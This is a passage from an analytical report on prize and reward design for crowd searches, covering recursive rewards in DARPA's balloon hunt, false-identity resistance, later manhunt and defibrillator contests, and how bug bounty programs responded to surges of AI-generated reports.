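The MIT team promised to pay out $4,000 for each balloon if it won. The first person to send in a balloon's correct location would get $2,000. Whoever had recruited that person would get $1,000, the recruiter's recruiter $500, and so on up the chain. Anything left over would go to charity.

Each member received a personal web link, so the team could see who had recruited whom. Suppose Alice recruits Bob, Bob recruits Carol, and Carol recruits Dave, who finds a balloon. Dave gets $2,000, Carol $1,000, Bob $500 and Alice $250. These payments add up to $3,750, and charity gets the other $250. With *r* people in the chain, the total is

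$4,000 × (1 − 1/2^*r*)

This is always below $4,000, so the team could not overspend however long the chains became.

This recursive reward shared the money for each balloon between the finder and the people whose recruiting led to that finder. Unlike in a split pot, a second person who reported the same balloon got nothing, so each balloon was still a race with a single winner within the team.

Whoever finds a balloon gets $2,000, regardless of the length of the recruitment chain. As Pickard and colleagues point out, people who receive a friend's link therefore have no reason to ignore it and sign up directly.

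### Why not pay the finder everything?

Tang and colleagues argue that offering the full $4,000 to whoever found the balloon instead could have discouraged people from spreading the word, because every new recruit would be another rival for the money.

The table illustrates this with an example from Pickard and colleagues, with their numbers converted into dollars. Three people, including you, know about the hunt, and you and one of the others each have a friend to recruit. The group is sure to find the balloon, and each member is equally likely to find it. The second row is a calculation added to their example.

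| Your average reward | Neither recruits | Only you recruit | Only the other recruits | Both recruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive reward | $667 | $750 | $500 | $600 |
| $4,000 to the finder | $1,333 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $800 |

With the recursive reward, you do better by recruiting, whatever the other person does, while if the finder gets everything, you do better by keeping quiet. Pickard and colleagues note that the recursive reward creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which both people recruit and each ends up with $600 instead of $667, but the team gains searchers. More generally, they prove that everyone recruiting all their friends is an equilibrium, as long as no single tree contains more than half the members.

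That example assumes that whatever a new member gains, the existing members lose. If recruits search places that nobody else would have looked at, they take nothing away from their recruiter, but paying the finder everything still gives nobody a reason to recruit. *Incentives to Invite Others to Form Larger Coalitions* (2020) uses a more general model and also concludes that the MIT rule gives members a reason to invite others.

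The recursive reward halves what a finder gets. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of finding a balloon and nobody to recruit could expect $200 from the MIT rule, assuming the team won, and $400 from a rule that paid finders everything. By the entry model described earlier, people whose search costs fall between those sums would search under the second rule but not under MIT's. Recruiting two people with the same chance of finding a balloon would make up the difference. The MIT rule therefore suits a hunt in which looking takes little effort and the difficulty is reaching people who happen to be in the right place. For a search that takes weeks of skilled work, halving the finder's payment could do more harm.

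The recursive reward also gives people who cannot search a reason to help. Somebody in Europe could not spot a balloon in Oregon, but could earn $1,000 by telling a friend in Portland who then found it. Tang and colleagues report that about one in three tweets spreading the MIT team's message came from outside the United States. *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* (2019), which describes an open innovation contest that used the same reward, makes a similar argument. An ordinary referral fee encourages people to tell friends who might enter, and a recursive one also encourages them to tell friends who might know somebody else who would.

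### How far the recruiting spread

The MIT team recruited nearly all its members in about 36 hours before the balloons went up. Its largest recruitment tree contained 602 people, and its deepest had 14 levels. Pickard and colleagues compare this with an online newsletter that rewarded subscribers for recommending it. Each person who spread the word brought in 0.26 new subscribers on average, compared with 0.80 new members for the MIT team.

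The reward may explain some of that gap, but the comparison is weak evidence that it does, because a one-day hunt with national news coverage differs in many other ways from a three-month newsletter campaign.

An average of 0.80 is also below one, so each chain tended to die out. A person who joined directly led to about five members, including that person. The team could not have reached thousands unless hundreds of people had joined directly, although DARPA describes it as growing from four people. Press coverage probably brought in many of those who joined directly.

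In *Impossible by Conventional Means*, Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2020) simulated recruitment across the United States using data on Facebook friendships, with chains that again tended to die out. A campaign was more likely to reach every state if it began in a state whose residents had friends spread evenly across the other states. Alaska was the best place to start and Delaware the worst.

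### What theory says about paying along a chain

Economists and computer scientists had studied this kind of problem before the balloon hunt. In 2005, Jon Kleinberg and Prabhakar Raghavan asked how large a reward it takes to get an answer from a network of self-interested strangers. *On Threshold Behavior in Query Incentive Networks*, by Arcaute, Kirsch and colleagues, extended this work, and *Sybil-proof Mechanisms in Query Incentive Networks*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2013), summarizes the results.

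In the model, one person in *n* knows the answer, and each person who hears the question can pass it to an average of *b* others. Under the contracts that Kleinberg and Raghavan studied, each person is promised a fixed sum if the answer comes back through them. That person promises part of the sum to the people they ask and keeps the rest.

When *b* is above 2, the reward needed for a reasonable chance of success grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so making the answer twice as rare adds a roughly constant amount. When *b* is between 1 and 2, the reward grows as a power of *n*, so the same change multiplies it. Arcaute and colleagues found the same threshold in a wider class of networks. They also found that if each person can ask only one other, the reward grows at least as fast as the factorial of *n*.

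In 2012, Manuel Cebrian, a member of the MIT team, and three co-authors studied split contracts. As in the MIT rule, a recruiter receives a fraction of what the recruit receives, but members can choose the fraction themselves. With these contracts, the threshold at 2 disappears, and the reward grows with the logarithm of *n* whenever *b* is above 1. Paying recruiters a share is therefore much cheaper than paying fixed sums in a sparsely connected network. Both kinds of contract become expensive if the sponsor wants to be almost as sure of an answer as the network allows.

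These results fit the balloon hunt only loosely. They require each person to reach more than one other on average, and the MIT team's members did not. The theory is also about how much it costs to get an answer at all, while the MIT team had a fixed $4,000 per balloon and needed to get the answer first.

### Reporting through a false identity

The MIT rule has a known weakness. Suppose Dave finds a balloon, uses his own link to sign up an invented friend, and reports the balloon under the friend's name. He collects both the finder's $2,000 and the recruiter's $1,000. A second invented friend, recruited by the first, would raise his total to $3,500.

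The team still pays less than $4,000, so the real recruiters and the charity lose money. With one false identity in the chain, Carol gets $500 instead of $1,000 and Bob $250 instead of $500. If recruiters expect this, they have less reason to recruit.

Pickard and colleagues found no successful case of it in their data, and suggest the hunt may have ended before people noticed the opportunity. They propose checking addresses or relying on the threat of prosecution. A sponsor who pays winners by name can also ask for identification.

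Chen and colleagues prove that split contracts cannot remove this temptation, and propose instead giving most of the money to the finder and the person who directly recruited the finder. Everyone further up the chain gets only a small payment for passing the message on. However many identities Dave invents, only one of them can collect the recruiter's large payment, and that payment shrinks as the chain grows longer. The sponsor also accepts the answer that arrives through the shortest chain, so inventing a friend makes Dave more likely to lose to another finder. This last deterrent fails if he knows that nobody else has found the target.

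Preventing false identities creates another problem, because genuine members can pretend to be one person. Tang and Zhang (2023), in *Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks*, prove that no rule can pay everyone in the chain and resist both kinds of cheating. Let *x*(*i*, *n*) be the payment to the *i*th person in a chain of *n*. If inventing one extra person never pays, then

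*x*(*i*, *n*) ≥ *x*(*i*, *n*+1) + *x*(*i*+1, *n*+1)

Applying the same condition to each payment on the right gives

*x*(*i*, *n*) ≥ *x*(*i*, *n*+2) + 2*x*(*i*+1, *n*+2) + *x*(*i*+2, *n*+2)

If three people never gain by posing as one, then

*x*(*i*, *n*) ≤ *x*(*i*, *n*+2) + *x*(*i*+1, *n*+2) + *x*(*i*+2, *n*+2)

Both can hold only if *x*(*i*+1, *n*+2), the payment to the middle person of the three, is zero or less.

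Tang and Zhang's conditions imply that if each recruiter gets half as much as the person they recruited, the finder's payment must fall by at least a third with every additional person in the chain. With $4,000 available, a finder who joined directly could get all of it. A finder with one recruiter would get $2,667 and the recruiter $1,333. In a chain of three, the payments would be $1,778, $889 and $444. Someone who joined directly would gain nothing by inventing a recruit, because the two payments would still total $4,000. But three real people in a chain would get $3,111 in total, and could share $4,000 by reporting as one person who had joined directly.

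Such a rule also has a drawback that the MIT version avoids, which is that anyone who received a friend's link would earn more by ignoring it. The simpler MIT rule seems preferable for a short hunt in which the organizers can check claimants' identities. *Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism* (2020) describes a class of alternatives for online networks, where checking identities is harder.

### Teams that relied on charity or an existing audience

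Other teams found many balloons without a recursive reward. The table draws on DARPA's reports, and on Tang and colleagues for the iSchools team's methods.

| Team | How it found helpers | Balloons |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Recursive reward, national television coverage | 10 |
| Georgia Tech | Prize promised to charity, national radio coverage | 9 |
| George Hotz | Almost 50,000 Twitter followers | 8 |
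| Groundspeak | Existing network of geocachers, who hunt for hidden objects as a hobby | 7 |
| Nerdfighters | Followers of a video blog | 7 |
| DeciNena | Links posted in comments on blogs | 7 |
| iSchools | Mostly public posts by strangers | 6 |
| iNeighbors | Existing neighborhood-watch network | 5 |
| Spot Big Red | Offers of payment for reports and confirmations | 1 |
| Harvard Business School | Alumni network, some news coverage | 0 |

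The Georgia Tech team started recruiting about three weeks before the hunt and promised any winnings to the American Red Cross. Tang and colleagues estimated its network at about 1,400 people. That was roughly a third the size of MIT's, and no member could expect any money, but the team came within one balloon of winning. It never received a report of the balloon in Katy, Texas.

Hotz announced his effort an hour before the balloons went up. The Nerdfighters posted a video the day before, and it had more than 90,000 views within 24 hours. About 2,000 of their followers actively looked for balloons. Leaders like these already had an audience, so they had less need to pay people to get their attention.

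The iSchools team, from five universities, tried to recruit observers through its members' mailing lists, but only a handful took part and they found one balloon. The team found most of its other balloons by searching Twitter and rival teams' websites. DARPA counted five correct locations that anyone could have found on Twitter by the end of the day.

The number of balloons each team found does not show which reward method worked best, because the teams differed in far more than their rewards. DARPA saw no decisive advantage in the strategies of the two leading teams and thought that media exposure set them apart. CNN featured the MIT team on the day of the hunt. The Spot Big Red team also promised payments and had what DARPA considered a fairly well-designed strategy, but it received no outside coverage and found one balloon. However, DeciNena found seven without national coverage, and the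 Harvard team found none despite being covered. Planning on the day also mattered. The Harvard team's leader admitted to spending too much effort on marketing and too little on the search.

Recruits also chose their teams. People who cared about the Red Cross could join Georgia Tech and people who wanted money could join MIT, so comparing the teams' sizes does not show how the same people would have responded to each offer. Even a perfect comparison would have measured only the effect of a team's internal rewards, because DARPA's prize rule was the same for everyone.

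### Separating true sightings from false ones

A single prize gives every team a reason to mislead its rivals, and some did so systematically. One group launched a decoy balloon in Royal Oak, Michigan, and staffed it with a fake DARPA official. About 3,000 of the Nerdfighters monitored other teams' messages and spread misinformation. Well-meaning people then repeated many of the false reports.

The MIT team received more than 200 reports, of which 30 to 40 were accurate. It had no trusted observers to send out, so it looked for inconsistencies. Tang and colleagues describe three checks:

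- **Small differences between reports.** People who had really seen a balloon described its position in different ways, by an address, a crossroads or a landmark. Invented reports tended to repeat exactly the same location.
- **Where a report came from.** One report of a balloon in Florida came from an internet address in the Los Angeles area.
- **Details that DARPA had not announced.** Genuine photographs taken close up showed the DARPA agent and a banner. Most doctored ones showed a distant balloon with neither.

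Georgia Tech preferred to speak to the person who had reported a balloon, since it is harder to keep up a lie in conversation. When that was impossible, the team called nearby businesses and asked somebody to look outside. It believed that its charitable purpose also discouraged false reports, but could not test this. Groundspeak and the Nerdfighters could send nearby members to check. DARPA reports that such checks usually took less than two hours.

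A sponsor can make reports easier to verify. DARPA's unannounced banner helped teams reject fakes, and its website told them whether a location was right. The sponsor should still plan for the work of verification. Teams did most of it in the balloon hunt, but a sponsor who takes reports directly from the public has to do it alone.

### The Tag Challenge

In 2012, the US State Department sponsored a similar hunt for people. *Targeted Social Mobilization in a Global Manhunt* (Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, 2013) describes it from the winning team's point of view. On March 31, five actors playing thieves followed planned routes, one each in Stockholm, London, Bratislava, New York and Washington. The organizers released a mug shot of each at 8 a.m. local time, and teams had 12 hours to find and photograph them. The prize was $5,000.

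The winning team photographed three of the five, although none of its members lived in any of the cities. Like the MIT team, it used a recursive reward, and Cebrian was a member of both teams. The second win is some evidence that recursive rewards work, but the team's experience may have helped as much as its reward rule.

Rutherford and colleagues do not report how many people searched. They recorded 1,000 individual visitors to the official website over about seven weeks, and 1,263 relevant tweets from people outside the teams. The winning team's Facebook page appeared on screens about 29,000 times, including repeated views by the same person. These numbers suggest a much smaller turnout than for the balloons. The prize was an eighth as large, but the task was also harder, because an actor in a crowd is less conspicuous than a red balloon over a park.

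People seem to have taken some care over whom they sent the message to. As the day approached, they addressed a growing share of tweets to particular people, and a growing share of those people lived in the five cities. Rutherford and colleagues compared the tweets with a simulation based on airline routes and estimate that people deliberately aimed about one message in three at the right places. They suggest paying recruiters more for reaching the target area quickly, whereas the MIT rule paid a recruiter the same for a friend in any city.

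Sabotage also returned. In their later review, Rutherford and colleagues report that opponents attacked the winning team's website and impersonated the team on social media. In a 2011 DARPA contest to reassemble shredded documents, the best team that relied on a crowd, led by a former member of the MIT team, failed to finish, partly because attackers repeatedly undid its members' work.

### Defibrillators in Philadelphia

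The MyHeartMap Challenge, held in Philadelphia in early 2012, asked people to find automated external defibrillators, which bystanders can use to restart a heart. Merchant, Asch and colleagues ran the contest for eight weeks and describe it in *A Crowdsourcing Innovation Challenge to Locate and Map Automated External Defibrillators* (2013). The person or team that reported the most devices would win $10,000. The organizers had also secretly chosen 200 devices at random from those they already knew about, and the first person to report each one would get $50.

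The grand prize rewarded dedicated teams, and the small prizes gave people a reason to report even a single device. Each of the 200 small prizes was in effect a separate search contest with one winner. Since nobody knew which devices were on the list, people had to report every one they found.

In all, 313 teams and individuals registered. They submitted 1,429 entries covering 852 different devices, 376 of which were unknown to both the organizers and the manufacturers. Penn Medicine's *MyHeartMap Challenge* page reports more than 1,500 devices, but that figure appears to count entries. The study's own weekly totals add up to 1,506 entries.

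Entrants found 123 of the 200 chosen devices, or 62%. This share is a useful measure of coverage because the organizers picked the devices at random from a list. It probably overstates coverage of the whole city, since devices in jails, nursing homes and restricted government buildings were hard for the public to reach and may also have been missing from the list. Repeated reports became more common during the contest. Based on the weekly totals, new devices made up about two-thirds of the entries in the first four weeks and one-third in the last four.

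The small prizes would have cost at most $6,150. Spread over all 852 devices, that comes to about $7 for being the first to report one. Entrants had to find a likely building, travel there, locate an employee who knew about the device and get permission to photograph it. For anyone without a realistic chance at the $10,000, the small prizes alone would hardly have made up for that work.

Many entrants had reasons besides money. Of the 203 who answered a questionnaire, 71% said they wanted to contribute to an important cause, 58% mentioned fun and 43% mentioned money. They could choose more than one answer, and people may be reluctant to admit they came for the money. The questionnaire also covered only people who had registered, so it can't show how many more would have entered for larger prizes.

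False reports were rare. The organizers confirmed 99% of the entries, mainly by comparing the location stored in each photograph with the building's address. They had warned that any team with more than 0.5% false entries would lose its chance at the grand prize, and they disqualified nobody. A made-up device could not win $50, because it would not be on the secret list. Merchant and colleagues add that a defibrillator is harder to fake than a balloon, and that people may hesitate to lie about a device that could save a life.

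| | Balloon hunt | Tag Challenge | MyHeartMap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | $40,000 for the first team to find all ten | $5,000 | $10,000 for the most devices, $50 for each of 200 |
| Length | Under nine hours | 12 hours in each city | Eight weeks |
| Known turnout | 4,367 registrants, 50 to 100 serious teams | 1,000 visitors to the official website | 313 teams and individuals registered |
| Finds | 10 of 10 | 3 of 5 by the winners | 123 of the 200, 852 in all |

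### Offering a single prize to teams

The balloon hunt shows that a single prize can attract dozens of serious teams even when the runners-up get nothing. DARPA ran the hunt only once and under one rule, so its turnout doesn't reveal whether a shared prize would have attracted fewer teams. The two later hunts have the same limitation. Their turnouts differ, but so do their tasks, publicity and prize sizes, so the controlled experiments on entry remain better evidence about the effect of sharing.

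Also, most of the people who helped the MIT team were offered $2,000 by the team rather than DARPA's winner-takes-all prize itself. That promise was worth something only if the other nine balloons were found and MIT finished first. Somebody who gave the team a one-in-ten chance of winning should have valued it at $200. That was ample payment for a passerby to send a message about a balloon, but it may have been too little to justify a long drive.

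DARPA could have removed this uncertainty by paying $4,000 for each balloon to the first person who reported it. Individuals could then have searched without joining a team, and a sponsor who values partial results would have gained from every find. But nobody would have had a reason to build a network of thousands, and DARPA wanted to see whether people could build one. A sponsor who needs only the locations should consider separate prizes, especially if one or two targets may be impossible to find.

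DARPA thought the balloon hunt's game-like character might have attracted teams as much as the prize did, and recommended repeating the hunt with no financial reward to find out. If nearly as many teams would have competed for nothing, the way DARPA divided its $40,000 could have made little difference to turnout.

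## Handling duplicate and false reports in software bug bounties

Software companies usually pay for each flaw separately, whereas DARPA paid only for all ten balloons together. A bug bounty is therefore many small search contests running at once, each with its own prize and usually a single winner. Apple, for example, pays only for the first complete and actionable report of an issue, so someone who submits a vague report early can lose the prize to a slower searcher who shows how to reproduce the flaw.

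Apple also refuses to pay anyone who publishes a flaw before the company has fixed it. Searchers therefore can't tell whether somebody else has already reported the flaw they are looking for. This makes the bounty a hidden winner-takes-all contest. In Halac and colleagues' two-person example, a hidden contest of this kind gave people less reason to try again after a failure than a public one did.

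Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, point out that slow repairs increase duplicate reports. Until the company fixes a flaw, more people can find it, but only the first to report it is paid. The company can reduce this wasted work by fixing flaws faster, without changing any prize.

### Sharing a fixed pool among everyone who reports a flaw

Security audit contests treat duplicates differently. The sponsor sets aside a fixed pool of money, people examine the same code until a closing date, and everyone who reports a serious flaw gets part of the pool. Code4rena's *Awarding* sets out the rules of one organizer. If *k* people report the same high-risk flaw, each receives

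10 × 0.85^(*k*−1) / *k*

shares of the pool. For a medium-risk flaw, the formula starts with 3 instead of 10.

| People who report the flaw | Shares each if they split 10 equally | Shares each under Code4rena's formula | Total shares under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.25 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 2.41 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.04 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.23 | 2.3 |

Suppose the pool is $20,000 and people find two high-risk flaws. One person finds the first, and three find the second. For each flaw, Code4rena adds 30% to the shares of the report it selects for publication. With that bonus, the lone finder has 13 shares and the other three have 3.13, 2.41 and 2.41. The lone finder gets $12,412. Of the three who found the second flaw, the one whose report was selected gets $2,989 and the other two get $2,299 each. These figures leave out Code4rena's bonuses for the best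 competitors overall and its rewards for minor flaws.

If each flaw were instead worth half the pool, split equally among its finders, the lone finder would get $10,000 and the others $3,333 each. Code4rena's formula therefore rewards people more than an equal split would for finding what others miss. It is a milder version of the rule that Collet and Korman found best for spreading searchers out, which pays nothing for anything found by more than one person.

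A report can earn far less when many others find the same flaw. In one of Code4rena's sample results, the only finder of one flaw earns about $4,800, while an ordinary report of another flaw, with full credit, earns $17 because there are 19 finders.

Code4rena also intends the formula to discourage people from reporting a flaw under several names. It works for a lone finder, who would earn 8.5 shares in total from two reports instead of 10 from one. But if one other person reports the same flaw, filing twice would raise the finder's total from 4.25 shares to 4.82. The gain would be larger under an equal split, from 5 shares to 6.67. An organizer that uses either rule still needs to check identities.

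A fixed pool caps what the sponsor pays, whereas the cost of a bounty program grows with the number of flaws. But searchers in a contest don't know what a flaw is worth until it closes. In the example, the lone finder would have taken the whole $20,000 if nobody had found the second flaw. Waiting for a closing date also works poorly for urgent flaws, so Code4rena has special rules to encourage prompt reporting of what it calls "live criticals".

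Code4rena announced in 2026 that it would shut down, according to AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena's 'wardens'*, but other organizers share pools similarly. Cantina's *Prize-pot Distribution* gives 10 points to the only finder of a high-severity flaw, 4.5 each to two finders and 2.7 each to three. These numbers fit a rule that cuts the combined points by 10% for each additional finder, compared with 15% at Code4rena.

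### How reports respond to larger rewards

The entry model predicts that a larger prize attracts more searchers, but predicting how many more requires knowing their costs. Sridhar and Ng estimated the effect from records of HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other firms, covering August 2014 to January 2020. They found a median elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2, so a 10% larger bounty brought in only 1% to 2% more valid reports. They conclude that searchers worked largely for reasons other than money.

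This estimate describes the market before AI tools changed it. The data also didn't include the severity of the flaws, so larger bounties could have attracted reports of more serious flaws without adding many reports to the total.

In July 2024, Google raised its bug bounty rewards for the most important flaws by about 200%. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studies this change using 957 distinct flaws that 487 people reported between January 2023 and December 2024.

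After Google increased its rewards, it received about 13 more valid flaws a month, a rise of roughly 37%. The statistical tests did not clearly establish that the larger rewards caused the rise in the total, but the number of high-value flaws rose strongly in response to the higher pay.

Some of these finds came from experienced searchers who turned to more valuable targets, and others came from a few very productive newcomers. The number of newcomers did not rise, so a sponsor who judged the change by participation alone would have missed most of its benefit.

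Other large companies did not raise their rewards during this period, so Google may have attracted some of these people from rival programs. An industry-wide increase might have a smaller effect. Wang and colleagues ended their main comparison in 2024 partly to avoid the later spread of AI tools, so the comparison doesn't show how people who use those tools respond to rewards.

Sridhar and Ng report that public programs attracted 3.5 times as many searchers as invitation-only ones but received roughly ten times as many invalid reports.

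### What AI changed

AI has made it easier to look for flaws and to write a convincing report without finding one. GitHub, a code-hosting site, wrote in May 2026 that new tools, including AI, had lowered the barrier to entry and that the number of legitimate reports had grown. Two months later, it changed its rules to reduce the number of low-effort and AI-generated reports.

Bugcrowd, another company that runs bounties, reported that its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026, *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*). The software project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. False reports pile up because an amateur can produce one in seconds, while an engineer may need hours to establish that the flaw doesn't exist, according to Bitdefender's *Apple's bug bounty program is drowning in so much AI slop*.

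But AI-assisted searchers have also found real flaws. Apple's iOS 26.6 update fixed almost 90 flaws, and Apple credited some of the finds to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex Security, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). The security firm Calif.io said in May that AI had helped it build a working demonstration of a serious macOS flaw in five days.

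Bynario, a seven-person company, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS flaws in three weeks. One set of flaws could give an attacker full control of a Mac. The count of 50 is less certain than the fixes in iOS 26.6, because Apple was still reviewing Bynario's findings when the reports about them appeared.

Valid reports can also arrive faster than anyone can handle them. The Internet Bug Bounty, which has paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, stopped accepting new reports in spring 2026. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* (2026), 80% of its payments had rewarded discoveries and 20% had supported repairs. HackerOne said this balance needed to change because AI had made flaws easier to find. Stricter checks on reports would not solve this problem, since a sponsor that can't repair the flaws it already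 knows about gains little from hearing about more.

### How Google, GitHub and Apple responded

Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source reward program on October 1, 2026. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid," in a notice quoted in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). The program still accepts reports about its software supply chain, and Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Rewards ranged from $100 to $31,337, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026).

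Google had first tried a narrower measure. In March it began to demand better proof for some reports (CSO Online, *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*, 2026), but it evidently still received too many invalid ones. Larger rewards probably did not cause the flood of invalid reports. Wang and colleagues had used this program for comparison because its rewards had stayed about the same since 2022.

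Despite the pause, Google has not given up on outside searchers or on AI. It paid outside searchers a record $17.1 million in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. Google's own AI agents were also finding flaws that people had missed, according to Keverenge's *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (2026). A company that scans its own code this way resembles the sponsor who hires an expert, and has the same reason to finish its own search before inviting the crowd.

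GitHub kept its program open to the public but announced that from July 27 it would pay an invited group much more than the public for flaws of the same severity (GitHub, 2026).

| Severity | Public program | Invitation-only program |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

To qualify for the higher rates in GitHub's VIP tier, a searcher needs one critical find, two high-severity, four medium or seven low. Newcomers to the public program have up to four initial submissions to establish a record. Public rewards are at most half of what they were. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that a critical flaw previously earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more.

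The prize for a newcomer's first critical find is worth more than $10,000, because it also gives access to higher payments later. Somebody who plans to search GitHub only once doesn't benefit from that, so the change probably discourages occasional searchers more than regular ones. Because submissions are limited, sending a doubtful report also uses up a chance that the searcher could have saved for a better one.

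In June 2026, Apple limited how many reports one person can have open and introduced a 30-day waiting period. 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings* and other outlets reported the change in August. Apple said that people could easily request a higher limit so that critical reports would still get through.

A limit on the number of reports blocks good reports as well as bad ones. Bynario reached Apple's limit after five reports in 2026 and could not submit its most serious finding. Apple contacted the company only after the *Financial Times* looked into the case. A small firm without press coverage might have waited longer or given up.

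Apple may also put a person's reports on hold for 180 days if they repeatedly send ineligible ones, including AI-generated claims that nobody has properly checked. After more than two such holds, Apple may remove the sender permanently.

For some kinds of flaw, Apple also places a "target flag" in its software, which searchers can capture to prove that a flaw is real. Apple pays sooner for reports with a captured flag and processes them even if the sender is on hold. The flag is a better test than a searcher's record because a newcomer can pass it and Apple can check the result quickly.

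### When more reports leave the sponsor worse off

In the entry model, an extra searcher costs the sponsor nothing unless that person wins. This isn't true when the sponsor must pay someone to check every report. Suppose a valid report is worth $30,000 to a company, the prize is $10,000 and each check costs $200.

Suppose each real flaw is worth $20,000 to a company after it pays the prize, and each report costs $200 to check. A thousand reports that each have a 0.5% chance of being valid contain five real flaws on average, which are worth $100,000, but checking the reports costs $200,000. Twenty reports that each have a 50% chance of being valid contain ten real flaws on average and cost $4,000 to check, leaving the company $196,000 better off. The first group has far higher participation, but it leaves the company $100,000 worse off than if it had closed the contest.

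But people have a financial incentive to send weak reports. A 0.5% chance of winning $10,000 is worth $50 on average, and an AI-written report costs almost nothing to file. Cutting the prize to $5,000 would lower that average to $25, which is still more than the cost of filing.

The company could instead ask for a deposit and keep it if the report turns out to be invalid. With *V* for the prize and *p* for the chance that the report is valid, a risk-neutral person breaks even when the deposit is

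*D* = *pV* / (1 − *p*)

If a report has a 0.5% chance of winning a $10,000 prize, a deposit of about $50, lost if the report fails, removes the expected profit from submitting it. The same deposit hardly affects someone with a 50% chance, who would lose about $25 on average against expected winnings of $5,000.

The right deposit depends on which reports are worth checking. If a valid report is worth *W* to the company, the bounty is *V* and a check costs *h*, a report is worth checking when its chance *p* of being valid is at least *h*/(*W* − *V*), which is 1% in the example. A deposit of about $101 deters reports below that threshold. If the company also counts lost deposits as income, reports slightly less likely to be valid become worth checking, and the deposit falls to about $67.

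A smaller prize requires a smaller deposit. For GitHub's $250 reward for a low-severity flaw, a deposit of about $1.26 would make it unprofitable to submit a report with a 0.5% chance of earning the reward.

These calculations assume that people know how weak their reports are. An amateur who trusts a false report from an AI tool, and believes it has a 50% chance of success, would file it even if the deposit were $5,000. Losing a few deposits might teach them to be more careful. Requiring a working demonstration would help sooner, because the amateur would discover while preparing it that the flaw wasn't real.

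A company can misjudge a valid report, and a searcher can lose the race to report a bug through bad luck. If the company keeps the deposit in these cases, it penalizes the people it wants to attract, particularly those who dislike risk or have little money. Cantina returns deposits on reports it rejects but considers honest, as Oyama and colleagues describe. But it then has to decide which rejected reports were honest, which takes some of the time that deposits are meant to save.

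More accurate AI tools would reduce the number of false reports but could increase duplicates, because people who use the same model may look in the same places. Suppose 20 people report the same real flaw at about the same time. With a single $10,000 prize, each can expect $500, which is ample payment for a report that took little work. If the company scaled the prize by Code4rena's formula, each person would get about $23. That would make an obvious flaw hardly worth reporting, but the company would pay less than $500 in total for a report worth $30,000 to it.

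### What restrictions cost in lost searchers

Oyama and colleagues list many rules that organizers have introduced since 2023. Immunefi, for example, limits new searchers to one report a day until they earn their first payment. The software project Node.js blocks newcomers without a record from reporting through HackerOne.

Some of these rules also affect capable searchers. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys but received no reward because reviewers demanded proof that would have required an actual attack.

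To find out whether such rules help the companies, Oyama and colleagues extend a model by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang in which searchers and criminals race to find the same severe flaws. Searchers enter until the expected profit of one more just covers the burden of the rules. If π(*n*) is each searcher's expected profit when there are *n* of them, and *c* is that burden, then

π(*n*) = *c*

Each searcher's profit falls as others join, so a heavier burden means fewer searchers. Criminals don't submit reports, so the rules don't burden them, and they are more likely to find a bug first when they have fewer rivals. The company suffers more damage from attacks but spends less on rewards and checks.

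In the main numerical example, stricter rules reduce the number of searchers from about 26 to 9. If checking is free, the company's total cost rises from 13.1 to 14.3 in the model's units. The stricter rules lower total cost only when checking costs more than 0.211 per unit of search effort. This threshold is higher for companies with more to lose from an attack, rising to 0.849, for example, when a successful attack costs 100 units instead of 30.

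A company that can freely adjust its bounty never gains from the stricter rules in the main example, because it can discourage surplus searchers by paying less. The same reasoning applied to ranked prizes, where a smaller single prize had the same effect as adding a second one, at no extra cost. But Oyama and colleagues acknowledge that the flood of reports followed the arrival of AI tools, not a change in bounties. Paying less would do little to stop reports that take almost no effort to send.

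Cutting rewards could also drive away skilled people. The maintainer of curl warned that even reducing the reward makes the work less attractive to some professionals. Apple had cut several macOS rewards before it introduced its limit, including one from $30,500 to $5,000. According to 9to5Mac, the researcher Csaba Fitzl warned that the cuts would reduce the already small number of people who study the Mac and make those who find bugs more likely to sell them to criminals.

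An organizer may not notice that its rules are harmful. In the main example, each remaining searcher works harder, and their chance of finding a given flaw first rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. Average earnings and success rates can therefore improve while the group finds less in total.

Oyama and colleagues offer a simple test that uses a company's own records. The rules have helped if the savings on rewards and checks exceed the number of valid severe reports lost multiplied by the cost of an attack. Suppose a company saves $300,000 and receives two fewer severe reports, and each attack would cost $100,000. Even if criminals exploited both flaws, the company would be $100,000 better off. With four fewer reports, the damage could reach $400,000, and the test would be inconclusive because criminals might never find those flaws.

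The model contains no worthless reports, so it is a weak guide to spam and omits the main benefit of deposits and proof requirements. It also assumes that criminals and searchers look for the same flaws. Estimates by the research organization RAND suggest that two parties rarely find the same flaw quickly. The overlap was below 1% within 90 days, although it reached about 40% over 14 years.

The paper's warning applies best to rules that burden everyone equally. Oyama and colleagues conclude that filtering out worthless reports is better than imposing a general barrier, as long as the filter seldom rejects genuine ones. By that standard, a refundable deposit or a quick proof has an advantage over a fixed limit on submissions.

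### Choosing a shortlist

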